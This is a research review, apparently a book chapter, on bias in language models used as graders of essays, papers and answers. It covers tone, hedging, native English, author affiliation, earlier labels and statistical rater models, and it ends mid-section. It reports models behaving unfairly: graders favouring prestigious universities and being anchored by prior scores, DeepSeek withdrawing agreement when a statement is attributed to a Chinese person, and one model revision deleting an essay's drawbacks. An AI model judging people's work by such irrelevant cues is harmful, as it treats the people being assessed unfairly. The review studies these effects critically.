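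Kishore knew the 0.23 was bias because the built-in reward for length affected only the models' scores. With real scores, there would be other explanations. For example, longer requests tend to contain more of the reasons and apologies that make a request polite, and the models might give more credit for these than people do. The probe also misses any reward for length that people and models share.

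Another possible explanation, from Kishore, is that the models spread their scores more widely than people do. Suppose quality has a standard deviation of one point and correlates at 0.4 with length. A model that exaggerates every difference in quality by 20%, but ignores length, would produce a slope for length of 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08. Kishore suggests adding the human score as a predictor, which removes this problem but allows noise in the human scores to affect the slope. If a model gave every text its true score, and the human scores had a reliability of 0.7, the slope for length would be about 0.14 even though the model had no bias. With a reliability of 0.87, as for Kishore's three raters combined, it would be 0.06. It makes sense to report both versions of the probe.

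Researchers can add more features to the equation, but they can adjust only for what they have measured. *Text and Causal Inference* (2020), a review of such methods, says their major assumption is that everything relevant has been measured. Sentence length and vocabulary are easy to measure, but word counts don't show whether an experiment had a suitable control group.

Kousha and Thelwall (2026), in *Which stylistic features fool ChatGPT research evaluations?*, studied 99,277 articles from the Research Excellence Framework, Britain's national assessment of university research. Several versions of ChatGPT had scored each article from its title and abstract. Kousha and Thelwall calculated each abstract's Flesch–Kincaid grade level, which uses sentence length and syllables per word to estimate how much schooling a reader needs. In a sample of 500 clinical medicine articles, the grade level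 correlated at 0.33 with ChatGPT's scores and at 0.12 with expert scores. In engineering, with far more articles, the correlations were 0.22 and 0.07.

The official scores for individual articles no longer exist, so the expert scores are Thelwall's own estimates in the clinical sample and departmental averages in engineering. A department's average is a very noisy measure of one article, which lowers the correlation, so the engineering gap is weak evidence. Noise is a less likely explanation in clinical medicine, where it would account for the whole gap only if Thelwall's estimates had a reliability of about 0.14. But ChatGPT saw only the title and abstract, so its scores were already more likely to be linked to the abstract's style. Difficult abstracts may also describe more technical research. Kousha and Thelwall acknowledge that they did not test causes, so "fool" in their title is a stronger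 word than the correlations support.

### Rewriting the same text

Alternatively, a language model can create the missing half of each pair by rewriting the text in another tone, and the grader then scores both versions. But the rewriting model also changes features other than tone.

Comparing a text with a single rewrite can be misleading, because the rewrite may change more than the feature being tested. Reber and colleagues added typos to film reviews that began with a vowel, then asked GPT-4o to change only whether each review began with a vowel. A reward model scored one of these reviews −7.6 and its rewrite, which began with a consonant, −5.6. GPT-4o had also corrected the typos, so the two-point difference can't be attributed to the opening letter alone. When GPT-4o rewrote the corrected version to begin with a vowel again, the score stayed at −5.6.

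They compare the rewrite with a rewrite of that rewrite, since both have had the same accidental corrections. They prove that this comparison gives the right average effect under two assumptions. The accidental changes must not depend on the direction of the rewrite, and their effect on the score must simply add to the effect of the feature under study. Tone may violate the first assumption, for example if making a text more hesitant also makes it vaguer.

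A simpler control is a paraphrase that changes the words but keeps the tone. If the paraphrase scores 0.2 points above the original, rewriting alone adds 0.2 points. Researchers can also compare two rewrites that shift the tone in opposite directions. In *Style over Substance?*, Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 5 rewrite 504 machine-learning papers in a more confident and a less confident tone, and asked six models to review them.

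Their results show why a control is necessary. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the original papers an average of 4.68 out of 10, the confident versions 4.58 and the hesitant versions 4.17. The confident versions scored higher than the hesitant ones but lower than the originals, probably because rewriting itself lowered the scores of both versions. Comparing only the originals with the confident versions would therefore suggest that confidence lowers scores.

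A manipulation check establishes whether the rewrite changed the tone, and by how much. Macharla Vasu and colleagues counted hedges such as "may" and boosters such as "clearly" per 1,000 words:

| Version | Hedges | Boosters |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.5 | 1.9 |
| Confident | 0.8 | 3.2 |
| Hesitant | 13.6 | 0.7 |

The hesitant versions differ from the originals much more than the confident versions do. A difference in score between the two versions could therefore be mostly a penalty for heavy hedging, and it is weaker evidence of what an author would gain by sounding bolder.

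If a rewrite makes no difference to the score, the change may have been too subtle for the test to detect. Macharla Vasu and colleagues compared another pair of rewrites, one in English typical of native speakers and one in English typical of non-native speakers, and the two received nearly the same scores. To check for this problem, they repeated the test and told the graders to give substantial weight to style. Four of the six models then clearly preferred the native version, so the test could detect a bias in those models. The other two, Qwen3 VL and GLM 4.7, still showed no significant preference, so the original null result is less informative for them.

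When a model reviewed the same paper repeatedly, its scores had a standard deviation of 0.48 to 1.24 points, depending on the model. A one-point difference between two versions of a single paper may therefore be only run-to-run noise. Averaging over 504 pairs reduces the standard error from this noise to between 0.03 and 0.08 points.

### Checking that the content survived

Software can compare the meaning of two versions, but it may miss important differences. Macharla Vasu and colleagues' rewrites had a semantic similarity to the originals of at least 0.997 out of 1. However, more than half of the sentences were identical, which would keep the score high however much the others changed. On a stricter measure of factual consistency, the confident versions scored 0.965 and the hesitant ones 0.895.

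People can better check whether a rewrite kept the original content if they don't know which version is the rewrite or how the grader scored it. In *Style Wins, Substance Loses*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) had two annotators compare rewritten research ideas with their sources, using 40 pairs for each style. The annotators found the same scientific substance in 97.5% of plain paraphrases and the same quality in 95%. For the most extravagant style, which combined a grand vision with claims of novelty and practical value, the figures were 87.5% and 82.5%. The style that changed the tone most therefore preserved the content least often, and it is also the style most likely to change a grader's score.

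One remedy is to discard rewrites that change an essay's content. *Content vs. Form* (2026), a study of school essays, used GPT-4o to compare every rewrite with its original and dropped the few whose content had changed. If many had been dropped, the remaining essays would have been the ones whose style is easy to change without altering the content, and the result might not apply to the rest.

### An example with human raters

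A content check gives a yes or no for each pair. Human raters can also score the versions to measure any difference in quality in points. The table shows an invented example, with a model grader's average scores for three versions of each of many papers.

| Version | Model's average score |
|---|---|
| Neutral original | 6.0 |
| Paraphrase in a neutral tone | 6.2 |
| Confident rewrite | 6.8 |

The confident version scores 0.8 above the original, but 0.2 of that comes from rewriting, which leaves 0.6. Human raters then score the paraphrases and the confident versions, with different people reading each so that nobody notices the change. Their average rises by 0.2. The model's rise exceeds theirs by

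$$(6.8 - 6.2) - 0.2 = 0.4$$

The size of the model's bias depends on why the human scores rose. If the confident rewrites accidentally made the arguments clearer, people were right to give them 0.2 points more, and the bias is 0.4. If the content is unchanged and the tone swayed people too, the bias is 0.6. The scores alone are not enough to tell which happened, but a blind check of the content can help.

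Each subtraction also adds uncertainty. If the model's rise of 0.6 and the human rise of 0.2 each have a standard error of 0.1, their difference of 0.4 has a standard error of 0.14 and a 95% interval from about 0.1 to 0.7.

Soumik made this kind of comparison in a paper on chatbot answers, also called *Judging the Judges*. On 30 pairs with the same content, people chose the version with headings and bullet points over plain prose 57% of the time. The rates for five models ranged from 53% to 97%. Soumik counts the excess over the human figure as bias, which is reasonable for the models near the top of that range. The human figure is too rough a standard for the others, because it comes from two people, one of them Soumik, who agreed on barely more than half of the pairs. They also answered a slightly different question, about which version they would prefer to read and use.

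### Why insensitivity to tone is not enough

A grader that gives every text a 5 is insensitive to tone, but it also can't distinguish good texts from bad ones. Testing whether a grader responds to style therefore also requires testing whether it responds to substance. Ji and colleagues propose three measures that do this for graders of research ideas.

The Style Bias Index (SBI) measures how far a change of style moves the score when the substance stays the same. Their formula subtracts the score of a plain version from both the styled version and the paraphrase, but the plain score cancels out, leaving

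$$\text{SBI} = \text{average of } |\text{score}(\text{styled}) - \text{score}(\text{paraphrase})|$$

The Substance Recognition Rate (SRR) is the share of pairs in which the idea with more substance gets the higher score. Each pair contains a plain version of an idea and one that the rewriting model has enriched with information, stripped of substance or given a logical flaw. For the Adversarial Win Rate (AWR), each pair contains a good idea in plain language and a poor one in persuasive language, and the rate is the share in which the good idea gets the higher score.

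| Imaginary grader | SBI | SRR | AWR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives every idea the same score | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Scores at random, with few ties | High | About 0.5 | About 0.5 |
| Rewards only persuasive style | High | Low | 0 |
| Judges only substance, without noise | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The top row resembles the result for OpenReviewer, a model trained to review papers. When it also received background literature from the field, its SBI was only 0.078, but its SRR and AWR were both zero.

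The SBI ignores the sign of each difference, so run-to-run noise raises it. A grader with no style bias, but with noise that has a standard deviation of 0.5 points, would have an SBI of about 0.56. This is almost the same as the average of 0.566 that Ji and colleagues report for four general-purpose models, so it isn't clear how much of their figure is bias. Scoring the same paraphrase twice would show how much noise contributes. Reporting the average signed difference would also help, because noise cancels out of it and it shows whether a style raises or lowers scores.

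The SRR isn't a pure measure of substance either, because enriched ideas are usually longer, and a grader that favours length gets credit for recognising substance. Soumik's study separates the two with a pair of tests. In one, a model padded a short answer to nearly three times its length, and a good grader should rate the two versions equally. In the other, a program cut a full answer to about 40% of its length, and a good grader should prefer the full one. All five models preferred the full answer at least 88% of the time, but a grader that simply preferred longer answers would have done the same, and three of the five also favoured the padded answers.

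### When tone belongs to the trait

These designs assume that tone is not part of the trait being graded, which is often untrue of essays. *Content vs. Form* took its levels of style from the scoring rubric of the SAT, an American university entrance exam, which rewards "skillful use of language". Systems that score essays commonly assess word choice, sentence fluency, style and voice, according to *CLEAR* (2025), a study of how models rewrite arguments. If a polished rewrite gets a better mark under such a rubric, the grader is working as intended. The rewriting test can still measure how much style affects the mark, and a school can then decide whether that effect is too large. The test can also show whether style affects a separate mark for ideas.

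Writing style is irrelevant in some other tests, such as situational judgment tests, which ask what a person would do in a difficult situation. *Measuring What Matters -- or What's Convenient?* (2026) examined a scoring system for one such assessment. Spelling errors barely affected its scores until they reached more than 30% of characters, while answers that were off topic lost many points. The two results are convincing together because spelling errors would also have had little effect on a system whose scores didn't depend on the content of the answers.

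Scientific merit lies between these cases, because clear writing is a legitimate part of a good paper. Macharla Vasu and colleagues therefore collected separate marks for soundness, significance, evidence and clarity. All six models gave higher marks for the first three when the tone was more confident, which is harder to defend than a rise in clarity alone.

### When a hedge changes the claim

Hedging a sentence can change its claim as well as its tone. "The drug may reduce mortality" is a weaker claim than "the drug reduces mortality." The hedged version is more accurate if the trial was small, and a good reviewer should prefer it, but it is needlessly vague if several large trials agree. A grader that scores the two versions differently therefore isn't necessarily biased.

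Macharla Vasu and colleagues told the rewriting model not to alter the strength of any claim, but their examples show how difficult that is. One original sentence says a rewrite "should preserve" a paper's content, while the confident version says it "preserves" the content, which turns a requirement into a statement of fact. When the researchers removed hedges and boosters before checking the hesitant papers, factual consistency rose from 0.895 to 0.935. They interpret this as a sign that the checking software is sensitive to such words, but it could equally mean that the words had changed what some sentences claimed.

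Reviewers who know the field could reduce the problem by marking the hedges the evidence requires, so the rewriting model changes only the others.

### When the effect varies with quality

Suppose a confident tone adds one point to the scores of weak papers and nothing to those of strong ones, and there are equal numbers of each. The average effect is half a point. Subtracting half a point from every confident paper's score would leave the weak ones half a point too high and the strong ones half a point too low. The average effect can also be zero if tone raises some scores and lowers others.

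Reber and colleagues therefore estimate the effect of removing a feature from texts that have it separately from the effect of adding it to texts that don't. The two can differ considerably. Macharla Vasu and colleagues split their papers into 252 accepted by the conference and 252 rejected, and the confident version won more often in both groups with every model. However, acceptance is only a rough guide to quality, and a finer split would need human scores for each paper. Those scores should be based on the original version. Sorting the papers by the model's own scores would mix the effect of tone into the measure of quality.

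## What rewriting experiments show about tone and framing

In the largest experiment on tone, all six model graders gave research papers lower scores when the wording was hesitant, while confident wording raised scores little or not at all. Macharla Vasu and colleagues used 504 papers submitted to the 2026 ICLR, a machine-learning conference, with 12 accepted and 12 rejected papers from each of 21 subject areas. Each grader reviewed one anonymous version of a paper at a time and rated it from 1 to 10. The researchers counted a rating of 5 or more as acceptance.

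### Confident and hesitant versions of the same paper

| Grader | Confident version rated higher | Hesitant version rated higher | Ratio | Average gap in points | Accepted only when confident | Accepted only when hesitant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40% | 6% | 7.0 | 0.41 | 21.0% | 2.8% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 52% | 9% | 6.0 | 0.51 | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3 VL | 36% | 10% | 3.7 | 0.31 | 0.2% | 0.0% |
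| GLM 4.7 | 55% | 19% | 2.9 | 0.78 | 19.6% | 7.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 20% | 8% | 2.7 | 0.14 | 5.6% | 1.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 36% | 27% | 1.3 | 0.22 | 15.1% | 10.1% |

All six preferences are statistically significant, but the ratios of 1.3 to 7.0 don't measure the size of the effect well, because they leave out ties and because run-to-run noise pushes them towards 1. Gemini's ratings vary the most between runs, so it has the lowest ratio, yet its average gap is larger than GPT-5.5's. GLM has the largest gap but only the fourth-highest ratio.

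Noise also inflates the number of decisions that change. When Gemini rated two versions that differed in how native their English sounded, it accepted only the first version in 11.1% of cases and only the second in 10.9%, so the difference in English had almost no net effect. The difference between the last two columns is therefore more informative than either column. A confident version raised the acceptance rate by 18 percentage points with Sonnet, 12 with GLM and about 5 with GPT-5.5 and Gemini. Gemma and Qwen accepted nearly everything, including papers the conference had rejected, so tone could hardly change their decisions.

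Sonnet had the highest ratio and also agreed best with human reviewers. Its ratings of the original papers scored 0.88 against the human reviewers' average, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match, while a single human reviewer scored 0.84 against the rest. This measure favours graders that avoid extreme ratings, but Sonnet's result is another case in which good agreement with people did not rule out an irrelevant influence.

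### A reward for confidence or a penalty for hedging

The hesitant versions are so heavily hedged that the score gap could be mostly a penalty for hedging. Comparing them with the originals is an imperfect check, because rewriting can itself lower scores. All the rewriting instructions also told the model to delete references to appendices, and a reviewer might give a paper credit for saying that the details are in an appendix.

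The native and non-native versions are a better control because the same model produced them under the same rules, and they contain about as many hedges and boosters as the originals. Their averages are available only to one decimal place.

| Grader | Original | Native and non-native rewrites | Confident rewrite | Hesitant rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.68 | 4.5 and 4.5 | 4.58 | 4.17 |
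| Gemma 3 27B | 7.12 | 7.2 and 7.2 | 7.24 | 6.73 |
| Qwen3 VL | 8.02 | 8.0 and 8.0 | 8.02 | 7.71 |
| GLM 4.7 | 6.28 | 6.2 and 6.1 | 6.12 | 5.34 |
| GPT-5.5 | 3.55 | 3.6 and 3.6 | 3.62 | 3.48 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 5.29 | 4.7 and 4.7 | 4.74 | 4.52 |

Every grader scored the confident rewrites within about 0.1 points of the control rewrites, and the hesitant ones 0.1 to 0.8 points below the controls. Nearly all of the gap between the confident and hesitant versions therefore comes from lower scores for hesitant wording. Only GPT-5.5 and Gemma rated the confident versions significantly above the originals, by 0.07 and 0.12 points. An author who already writes plainly would gain very little from bolder wording, at least with changes as modest as those tested here.

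Macharla Vasu and colleagues also changed hedges and boosters separately, with a program that used word lists to edit the existing rewrites. The table shows how often the edited version scored higher and how often the unedited one did.

| Edit | GPT-5.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedges added to the confident version | 7% / 23% | 6% / 39% | 26% / 40% |
| Boosters removed from the confident version | 14% / 15% | 14% / 23% | 28% / 31% |
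| Boosters added to the hesitant version | 7% / 21% | 12% / 23% | 22% / 37% |

Adding hedges lowered scores with all three graders, while removing boosters made a difference only with Sonnet. But adding boosters to the hesitant version also lowered scores, which a simple preference for confident writing cannot explain. The mix of hedges and boosters may have made the paper seem inconsistent, or the program may have produced clumsy sentences by inserting words from a list. Clumsiness could also explain part of the penalty for added hedges. With GPT-5.5 and Gemini, added boosters lowered scores about as much as added hedges, although the program inserted only about two boosters per 1,000 words, compared with about six hedges. Only Sonnet penalized hedges clearly more than boosters. Inserting neutral words at the same rate would show how much the insertion itself lowers scores.

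An older benchmark, *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024), similarly found that model graders marked answers down for expressing either certainty or uncertainty, and more heavily for uncertainty.

### Whether the hesitant papers still made the same claims

The hesitant rewrites changed fewer sentences than the native ones but seem to have changed the meaning of those sentences more. The rewriting model left 72% of the sentences unchanged in the hesitant versions and 57% in the native ones, yet the hesitant versions had the lowest factual consistency with the originals, 0.895 against 0.963 for the native versions. If unchanged sentences score close to 1, the changed sentences average roughly 0.63 in the hesitant versions and 0.91 in the native ones. Removing all hedges and boosters before the comparison raises the 0.63 only to about 0.75.

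The published examples fit this. Where an original says the researchers evaluate something, the hesitant version says they "attempt to assess" it, and a careful human reviewer might well give the hesitant version a lower mark for soundness.

The reviewing instructions told the graders not to give vague sections the benefit of the doubt, but this seems to have contributed little to the penalty. On a subset of 126 papers, Sonnet preferred the confident version in 36% of cases and the hesitant one in 4% under the full instructions. Under a shorter set without that warning, the figures were 35% and 4%.

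Macharla Vasu and colleagues found that graders give heavily hedged papers lower scores. They conclude that graders reward confident rhetoric "independent of scientific content", but their data don't support a claim that broad. Because they checked the content only with software, we don't know how much of the drop in scores is a reaction to tone and how much is a reasonable response to weaker claims.

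### Native and non-native English

The six graders preferred the native version 0.9 to 1.3 times as often as the non-native version, and none of the differences was significant. Four graders gave the native versions slightly better marks for clarity, a criterion that style should affect. In the subset of 126 papers, the researchers also combined the two kinds of rewrite. All six graders preferred confident non-native English to hesitant native English, and the preference was significant for four of them.

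Both versions were grammatical and fit for publication, so this comparison didn't cover texts with errors or slang. Jadhav, Danve and Shaw (2026), in *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models*, tested such texts with 20 questions each in mathematics, programming and essay writing. They wrote a good answer to every question and made versions with grammatical errors, informal language and non-native phrasing. Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B were told not to penalise style and graded the answers from 1 to 10.

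| Change to the essay | Points lost, Llama | Points lost, Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Informal language | 1.90 | 1.20 |
| Non-native phrasing | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| Grammatical errors | 0.60 | 0.30 |

In mathematics and programming, only one of 12 comparisons showed a significant loss. Style may matter less when there is a definite right answer, but most of the mathematics answers also scored near the maximum, which makes a small effect hard to detect. The essay comparisons included no neutral paraphrase and no independent check of content, so an informal version may have lost some of the argument along with the formality.

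People also react to the style of English. Macharla Vasu and colleagues describe a controlled experiment in which Politzer-Ahles, Girolamo and Ghali (2020) found preliminary evidence that reviewers rate the same scientific content lower when it is written in non-native-like English. Because the researchers altered the texts by hand, they used only abstracts. Two other studies are consistent with this finding but are weaker evidence about style. Submissions to the medical journal *Stroke* from countries where English is not the main language got lower priority scores and were less often successful, even after adjustment for other factors, but such papers can differ in many ways besides style. A simulated peer review found a modest association between writing style and recommendations to publish.

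None of these studies gave people and models the same rewritten papers, so neither the near-absence of an effect in the six models nor the penalty for hedging shows whether models are more or less fair than human reviewers.

### Style and substance in research ideas

Ji and colleagues tested a wider range of styles. They took 600 ideas from machine-learning conference papers and had DeepSeek-V3 write 15 variants of each, including a grand vision, an overconfident version, a hollow version and a logically flawed one. Graders rated the variants for novelty, feasibility, significance, rigour and clarity, given either no background literature, papers from the same field, or papers retrieved for the specific idea.

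The style bias averaged 0.566 points but varied across these criteria. It was largest for clarity (1.185), followed by feasibility (0.702), which implies an average of about 0.31 for the other three. Style can legitimately affect clarity, so the evidence that it sways judgments of novelty or rigour is weaker than one might infer from the overall average. Small shifts can still matter when ideas compete for a few places. After a change of style, 4.6% of the top five ideas and 15.9% of the top 30 fell out of those groups.

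The researchers then trained a module that reads each idea first and gives the grader a note with the type of style, its distance from neutral writing and a warning about what not to reward. The grader itself stays the same. The table shows the Style Bias Index (lower is better), the Substance Recognition Rate and the Adversarial Win Rate, averaged over four general-purpose models.

| Method | Style bias | Substance recognition | Good plain idea wins |
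|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary grading | 0.566 | 0.504 | 0.554 |
| Request to consider style before scoring | 0.581 | 0.551 | 0.571 |
| Notes from an untrained language model | 0.999 | 0.560 | 0.853 |
| Notes from the trained module | 0.501 | 0.759 | 0.899 |

Style bias improved only slightly overall because the module reduced it in the two smaller models and increased it in the two larger ones. Averaged over the three background settings, it fell from 0.64 to 0.38 for Qwen3.5-4B and from 0.98 to 0.62 for Llama 3.1 8B, but rose from 0.28 to 0.51 for Qwen3.5-27B and from 0.37 to 0.49 for DeepSeek-V3.2.

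Substance recognition improved in all four models, most of all in Llama (from 0.14 to 0.57) and Qwen3.5-27B (from 0.46 to 0.88). The published standard errors are too small because they equal the variance for 100 pairs rather than its square root. The correct standard error is up to 0.05 for a single rate, and the average gain is still far larger than chance would explain. A bigger concern is that the gain may not carry over to new texts, because the module learned to name types of style and may partly recognise patterns typical of the model that wrote the variants. Testing the module on other styles and with another rewriting model would show whether the gain carries over.

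### Scoring features before the whole answer

Changes of style had much less effect on a scoring system for a situational judgment test. In *Measuring What Matters -- or What's Convenient?*, Cole Walsh and Rodica Ivan altered 545 short answers about situations such as a quarrel between two project leaders. The system uses OpenAI's GPT-5 models to score answers from 1 to 5, and the unaltered answers averaged 3.11.

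| Change to the answer | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 3.11 |
| Statement of the skill being tested added | 3.09 |
| Summary of the situation added | 3.12 |
| Stock phrase about being respectful added | 3.28 |
| Whole answer repeated | 2.82 |
| 30% of characters altered | 2.98 |
| Rewritten at a third-grade reading level | 2.89 |
| Rewritten at a thirteenth-grade reading level | 3.22 |
| Moved to another question about the same skill | 2.38 |
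| Moved to a question about a different skill | 1.69 |

The summary made answers 77% longer without raising the score, whereas repeating the whole answer had raised scores in an earlier system by 0.93 points on a six-point scale. Scores rose by 0.33 points from the lowest reading level to the highest, but the simplest versions were also about a fifth shorter than the originals, so they may have lost content. Walsh and Ivan note that human raters in earlier research gave texts with and without spelling errors very different scores, which suggests that a model could be less sensitive to spelling than people are.

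The design of the system may explain these results. A language model does not choose the final score. It first judges specific features of the answer, and a regression fitted to human ratings then combines them:

$$\text{score} = b_0 + b_1 f_1 + b_2 f_2 + \dots + b_n f_n$$

Suppose a score is $1.5 + 1.2f_1 + 0.8f_2$, where $f_1$ is 1 if the answer proposes a way to settle the quarrel and 0 if not, and $f_2$ is 1 if it acknowledges both sides and 0 if not. An answer that does both gets 3.5. Adding a summary of the situation changes neither feature, so the score stays at 3.5. If a model instead reads the whole text and picks a number, length or polish can influence the score directly.

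However, the model's judgment of a feature can evidently depend on how the text presents it. Repeating an answer lowered its score by 0.29 points, which would not have happened if the features recorded only whether something is present. Another drawback is that answers to the wrong question still averaged 2.38 when they concerned the right skill, and only 13% of them got the minimum score, probably because they contained some of the features that the system rewards.

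This experiment also differed from the others in ways besides the feature step. The answers averaged 54 words rather than the length of a research paper, the regression was trained on about 26,500 human-rated answers, and the researchers did not test hesitant or confident wording. Both researchers work for Acuity Insights, the company that runs the assessment. A fairer comparison would have one model grade the same rewritten texts both directly and through features.

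### Author names and nationalities

Other experiments changed only the framing. *Justice in Judgment* (Macharla Vasu, Sheth and colleagues, 2025) attached invented authors to 252 ICLR papers and had nine models, mostly small and now old, review them. Each paper appeared with author affiliations from eight highly ranked and eight lower-ranked universities.

All nine models favoured highly ranked universities, but the rating usually did not change. For rejected papers, Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite gave the highly ranked university the better rating in 26.9% of comparisons and the lower-ranked one in 7.6%, with ties in the rest. For Llama 3.1 70B, the figures were 4.0% and 0.9%. An author with 100 publications at leading venues got a better rating than one with none in 20% to 50% of comparisons, and the reverse was rare. Results for men's and women's names were mixed.

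The researchers also report a stronger "hidden" bias when they replace the rating a model gives with the average of all possible ratings, weighted by the model's probabilities. By this measure, Ministral 8B favoured the highly ranked university in 68.6% of comparisons on accepted papers, up from 4.3% with the ratings it gave. Because a difference of 0.01 points counts as favouring a university, the higher percentage shows a consistent preference but not necessarily a large one.

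Labels can have much larger effects on politically sensitive texts. Germani and Spitale found that the agreement of DeepSeek's reasoning model with statements fell by 6 percentage points overall, and by 24 on international politics, when a label attributed them to a person from China. In one case the model agreed 85% with a statement supporting Taiwan's independence when it was attributed to "a person" and 0% when it was attributed to "a person from China". It justified the 0% by saying that a Chinese person should support the One-China principle. The models rated agreement rather than quality, so the figures can't be applied to essay marks, but they do show that a label can change the question a model answers.

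### Earlier grades

In the experiment by Kapetanovic and colleagues, a randomly chosen low previous score lowered Claude Sonnet 4.5's ratings by 0.71 points out of 5 and GPT-4.1's by 0.41. The share of texts that reached the pass mark of 4 fell by 22 and 14 percentage points, respectively. Llama 3.1 8B showed no clear effect. On one creative text, GPT-4.1 reacted about equally to previous scores of 1.0 and 3.9, so whether the previous grade was failing mattered more than how low it was. On a summary, however, its rating rose by about 0.27 points for each extra point in the previous score.

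The same happened when GPT-4.1 sorted messages into categories. An earlier system had sorted a company's messages into three classes, and people had supplied the correct labels. GPT-4.1 corrected 21.6% of the system's 222 errors when it did not see the old label and 11.3% when it did. On 219 messages that the system had classified correctly, showing GPT-4.1 a wrong label reduced its accuracy from 76.3% to 68.5%.

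Following an earlier label can be reasonable. The experiments used only wrong labels, but real labels are often right and can be useful evidence. However, a second grader who has seen the first one's verdict is no longer independent, so their agreement is weak evidence that either is correct.

### Emotional wording and claimed support

*Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, 2026) compared two graders from 2024 with five from 2026. The graders chose the better of two answers before and after the researchers added an irrelevant cue. To allow for noise, the researchers took the share of verdicts that changed after the cue was added and subtracted the share that changed when the same request was sent twice.

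Claims that most people preferred an answer, or that a famous model had written it, had little effect on the five newer graders, and none showed a bias towards such answers by the study's definition. Reactions to emotional wording and citations had not weakened since 2024, although the newer graders tended to judge an answer more harshly if it had an invented citation, which may be sound judgment.

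The study also included eight typed decision models, which return a probability for each permitted answer instead of writing text. When the better answer was rewritten to sound cheerful, sad, angry or fearful, the typical accuracy of these models fell from 99% to 42%. Here too the rewrite may have changed more than the tone. Both answers in each pair were correct, and one was better only because it was clearer and more coherent. An emotional outburst in a mathematics solution can easily remove that advantage. Some rewrites changed almost every grader's verdict and others changed almost none, so the particular rewrite seems to matter more than emotion in general.

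Language models also change the emotional content of text when asked only to revise it. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) found that language models added emotional language when revising essays on self-driving cars, while human revisions barely changed the amount. One model revision removed all mention of the cars' drawbacks.

### Telling the grader to ignore it

The easiest remedy is to instruct the model to disregard style or framing, but this has worked poorly. The two models in the study by Jadhav and colleagues marked essays down despite such an instruction, and a request to consider style first did not reduce style bias in the experiment by Ji and colleagues.

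Kapetanovic and colleagues compared grading with and without a warning to disregard earlier scores. GPT-4.1's rating of one summary fell by 0.43 points without the warning and by 0.46 with it. Asking for step-by-step reasoning increased the fall to 0.63. The warning worked better on the company's messages, where accuracy was 74.4% with or without a wrong label, although the margin of error is about ±5 percentage points.

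## How far research on human raters applies to models

The terms "anchoring", "halo" and "severity" come from research on people. Researchers who apply them to model graders may be borrowing statistical methods, a list of effects to look for, or a psychological explanation of those effects. Any of these can be useful without the others. For example, a Rasch analysis can show that a language model grades severely even if the reasons people grade severely don't apply to it.

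### Statistical methods

Methods for estimating the severity and variance components of human ratings can arguably be applied to models, because the formulas need only a table of scores, whether people or models produced them. Models also make some designs easier. People can rarely mark every essay in a large collection, and they may remember an essay when they mark it again, but Sunkavalli's 12 models marked every Portuguese essay three times.

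The argument against applying these methods to language models is that the models don't fully meet some of the methods' assumptions. The Rasch model assumes some randomness in scoring, so an essay that only just deserves a 4 should sometimes get a 3. Kishore, citing a 2024 study by Yamashita, warns that nearly deterministic graders can look too consistent for such a model.

Kim, Lee and Shin (2025), in *The potential advantages of using an LLM-based chatbot for automated writing evaluation*, compared a chatbot built on GPT-4 Turbo with two certified human raters on 465 short English essays by Korean pupils. The human raters had infit values of 1.0 and 1.1, while the chatbot had an infit of 0.8 and an outfit of 0.7. The researchers suspect that the chatbot's low values reflect a mechanical rating pattern, but it may simply have been closest to the consensus. Its scores correlated with each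 human rater's at 0.87 to 0.91, slightly higher than the human raters' correlation with each other (0.85 to 0.88). Its scores were also nearly as spread out as the human scores, so it wasn't just staying in the middle of the scale. An earlier chatbot, tested on 50 essays, had high fit values instead, at 1.33 and 1.34.

Low randomness also changes the unit of the Rasch scale. If people pass one essay 50% of the time and a better one 73% of the time, the odds of passing are 1 and 2.7, and the essays are one logit apart. If a panel of models passes the same essays 50% and 95% of the time, they are 2.9 logits apart. An analysis of the models' scores alone could show normal fit because the scale has stretched. *Can Large Language Model-Generated Responses Support Assessment Development?* (2026) found this pattern when a language model answered a questionnaire as different people. On the human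 scale, 12 of the 14 questions had infit values of only 0.45 to 0.68. On a scale built from the model's own answers, the same regularity appeared as a wider spread of question difficulties. Spreads in logits therefore aren't directly comparable between human and model panels.

Counting repeated runs as separate ratings makes Rasch estimates look more precise than they are. The Rasch model assumes that ratings are independent once the text, item and grader are accounted for. If a language model gives the same score five times at temperature 0 and an analyst enters all five, the standard error falls by more than half, although the repeats add no information about the text.

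Generalizability theory treats raters as a random sample from a larger population. Exam boards don't choose raters at random, but they can draw on thousands of qualified teachers. Only a few companies make the most capable models, and these models may have learned from much of the same text. Kishore's option of treating the chosen models as fixed avoids the assumption of random sampling, but the results then apply only to those models.

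Sachdeva and Boudol follow a tradition in which analysts treat poor fit as information about the raters, the questions or the trait, and don't loosen the measurement model to remove it. Poor fit therefore doesn't always mean that the method has failed. One example is their finding that the hate speech scale differs between people and language models.

### The catalogue of effects

Human rater effects have proved a good guide to what to check in models, but the same effect can take a different form in models than in humans.

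| Effect | In human raters | In model graders |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | Varies between raters | Varies between models, sometimes far more than between trained raters |
| Halo | Common, though hard to separate from real differences in quality | Present, with no clear evidence that it is stronger than in people |
| Central tendency | Some raters avoid the ends of the scale | Varies by model; one version of Mistral Small gave 93% of proposals the same score |
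| Drift | Severity can change over weeks or months | Little reason for it while the model and software stay fixed, but a new version can change severity abruptly |
| Fatigue | Can build up during a marking session | Cannot build up across separate requests |
| Order of marking | One essay can affect the mark for the next | Cannot arise across separate requests, but can when one request contains several texts |

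The list of human rater errors also leaves out errors that people seldom make. A few extra line breaks in the instructions would hardly change a teacher's marks, but they might change a model's, so Choi and colleagues tested them. People and models may also struggle with different texts. Cong and colleagues found that summaries made by copying sentences from the article were hard for the models to judge 52% of the time and hard for people 39% of the time.

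### Marking many texts in one conversation

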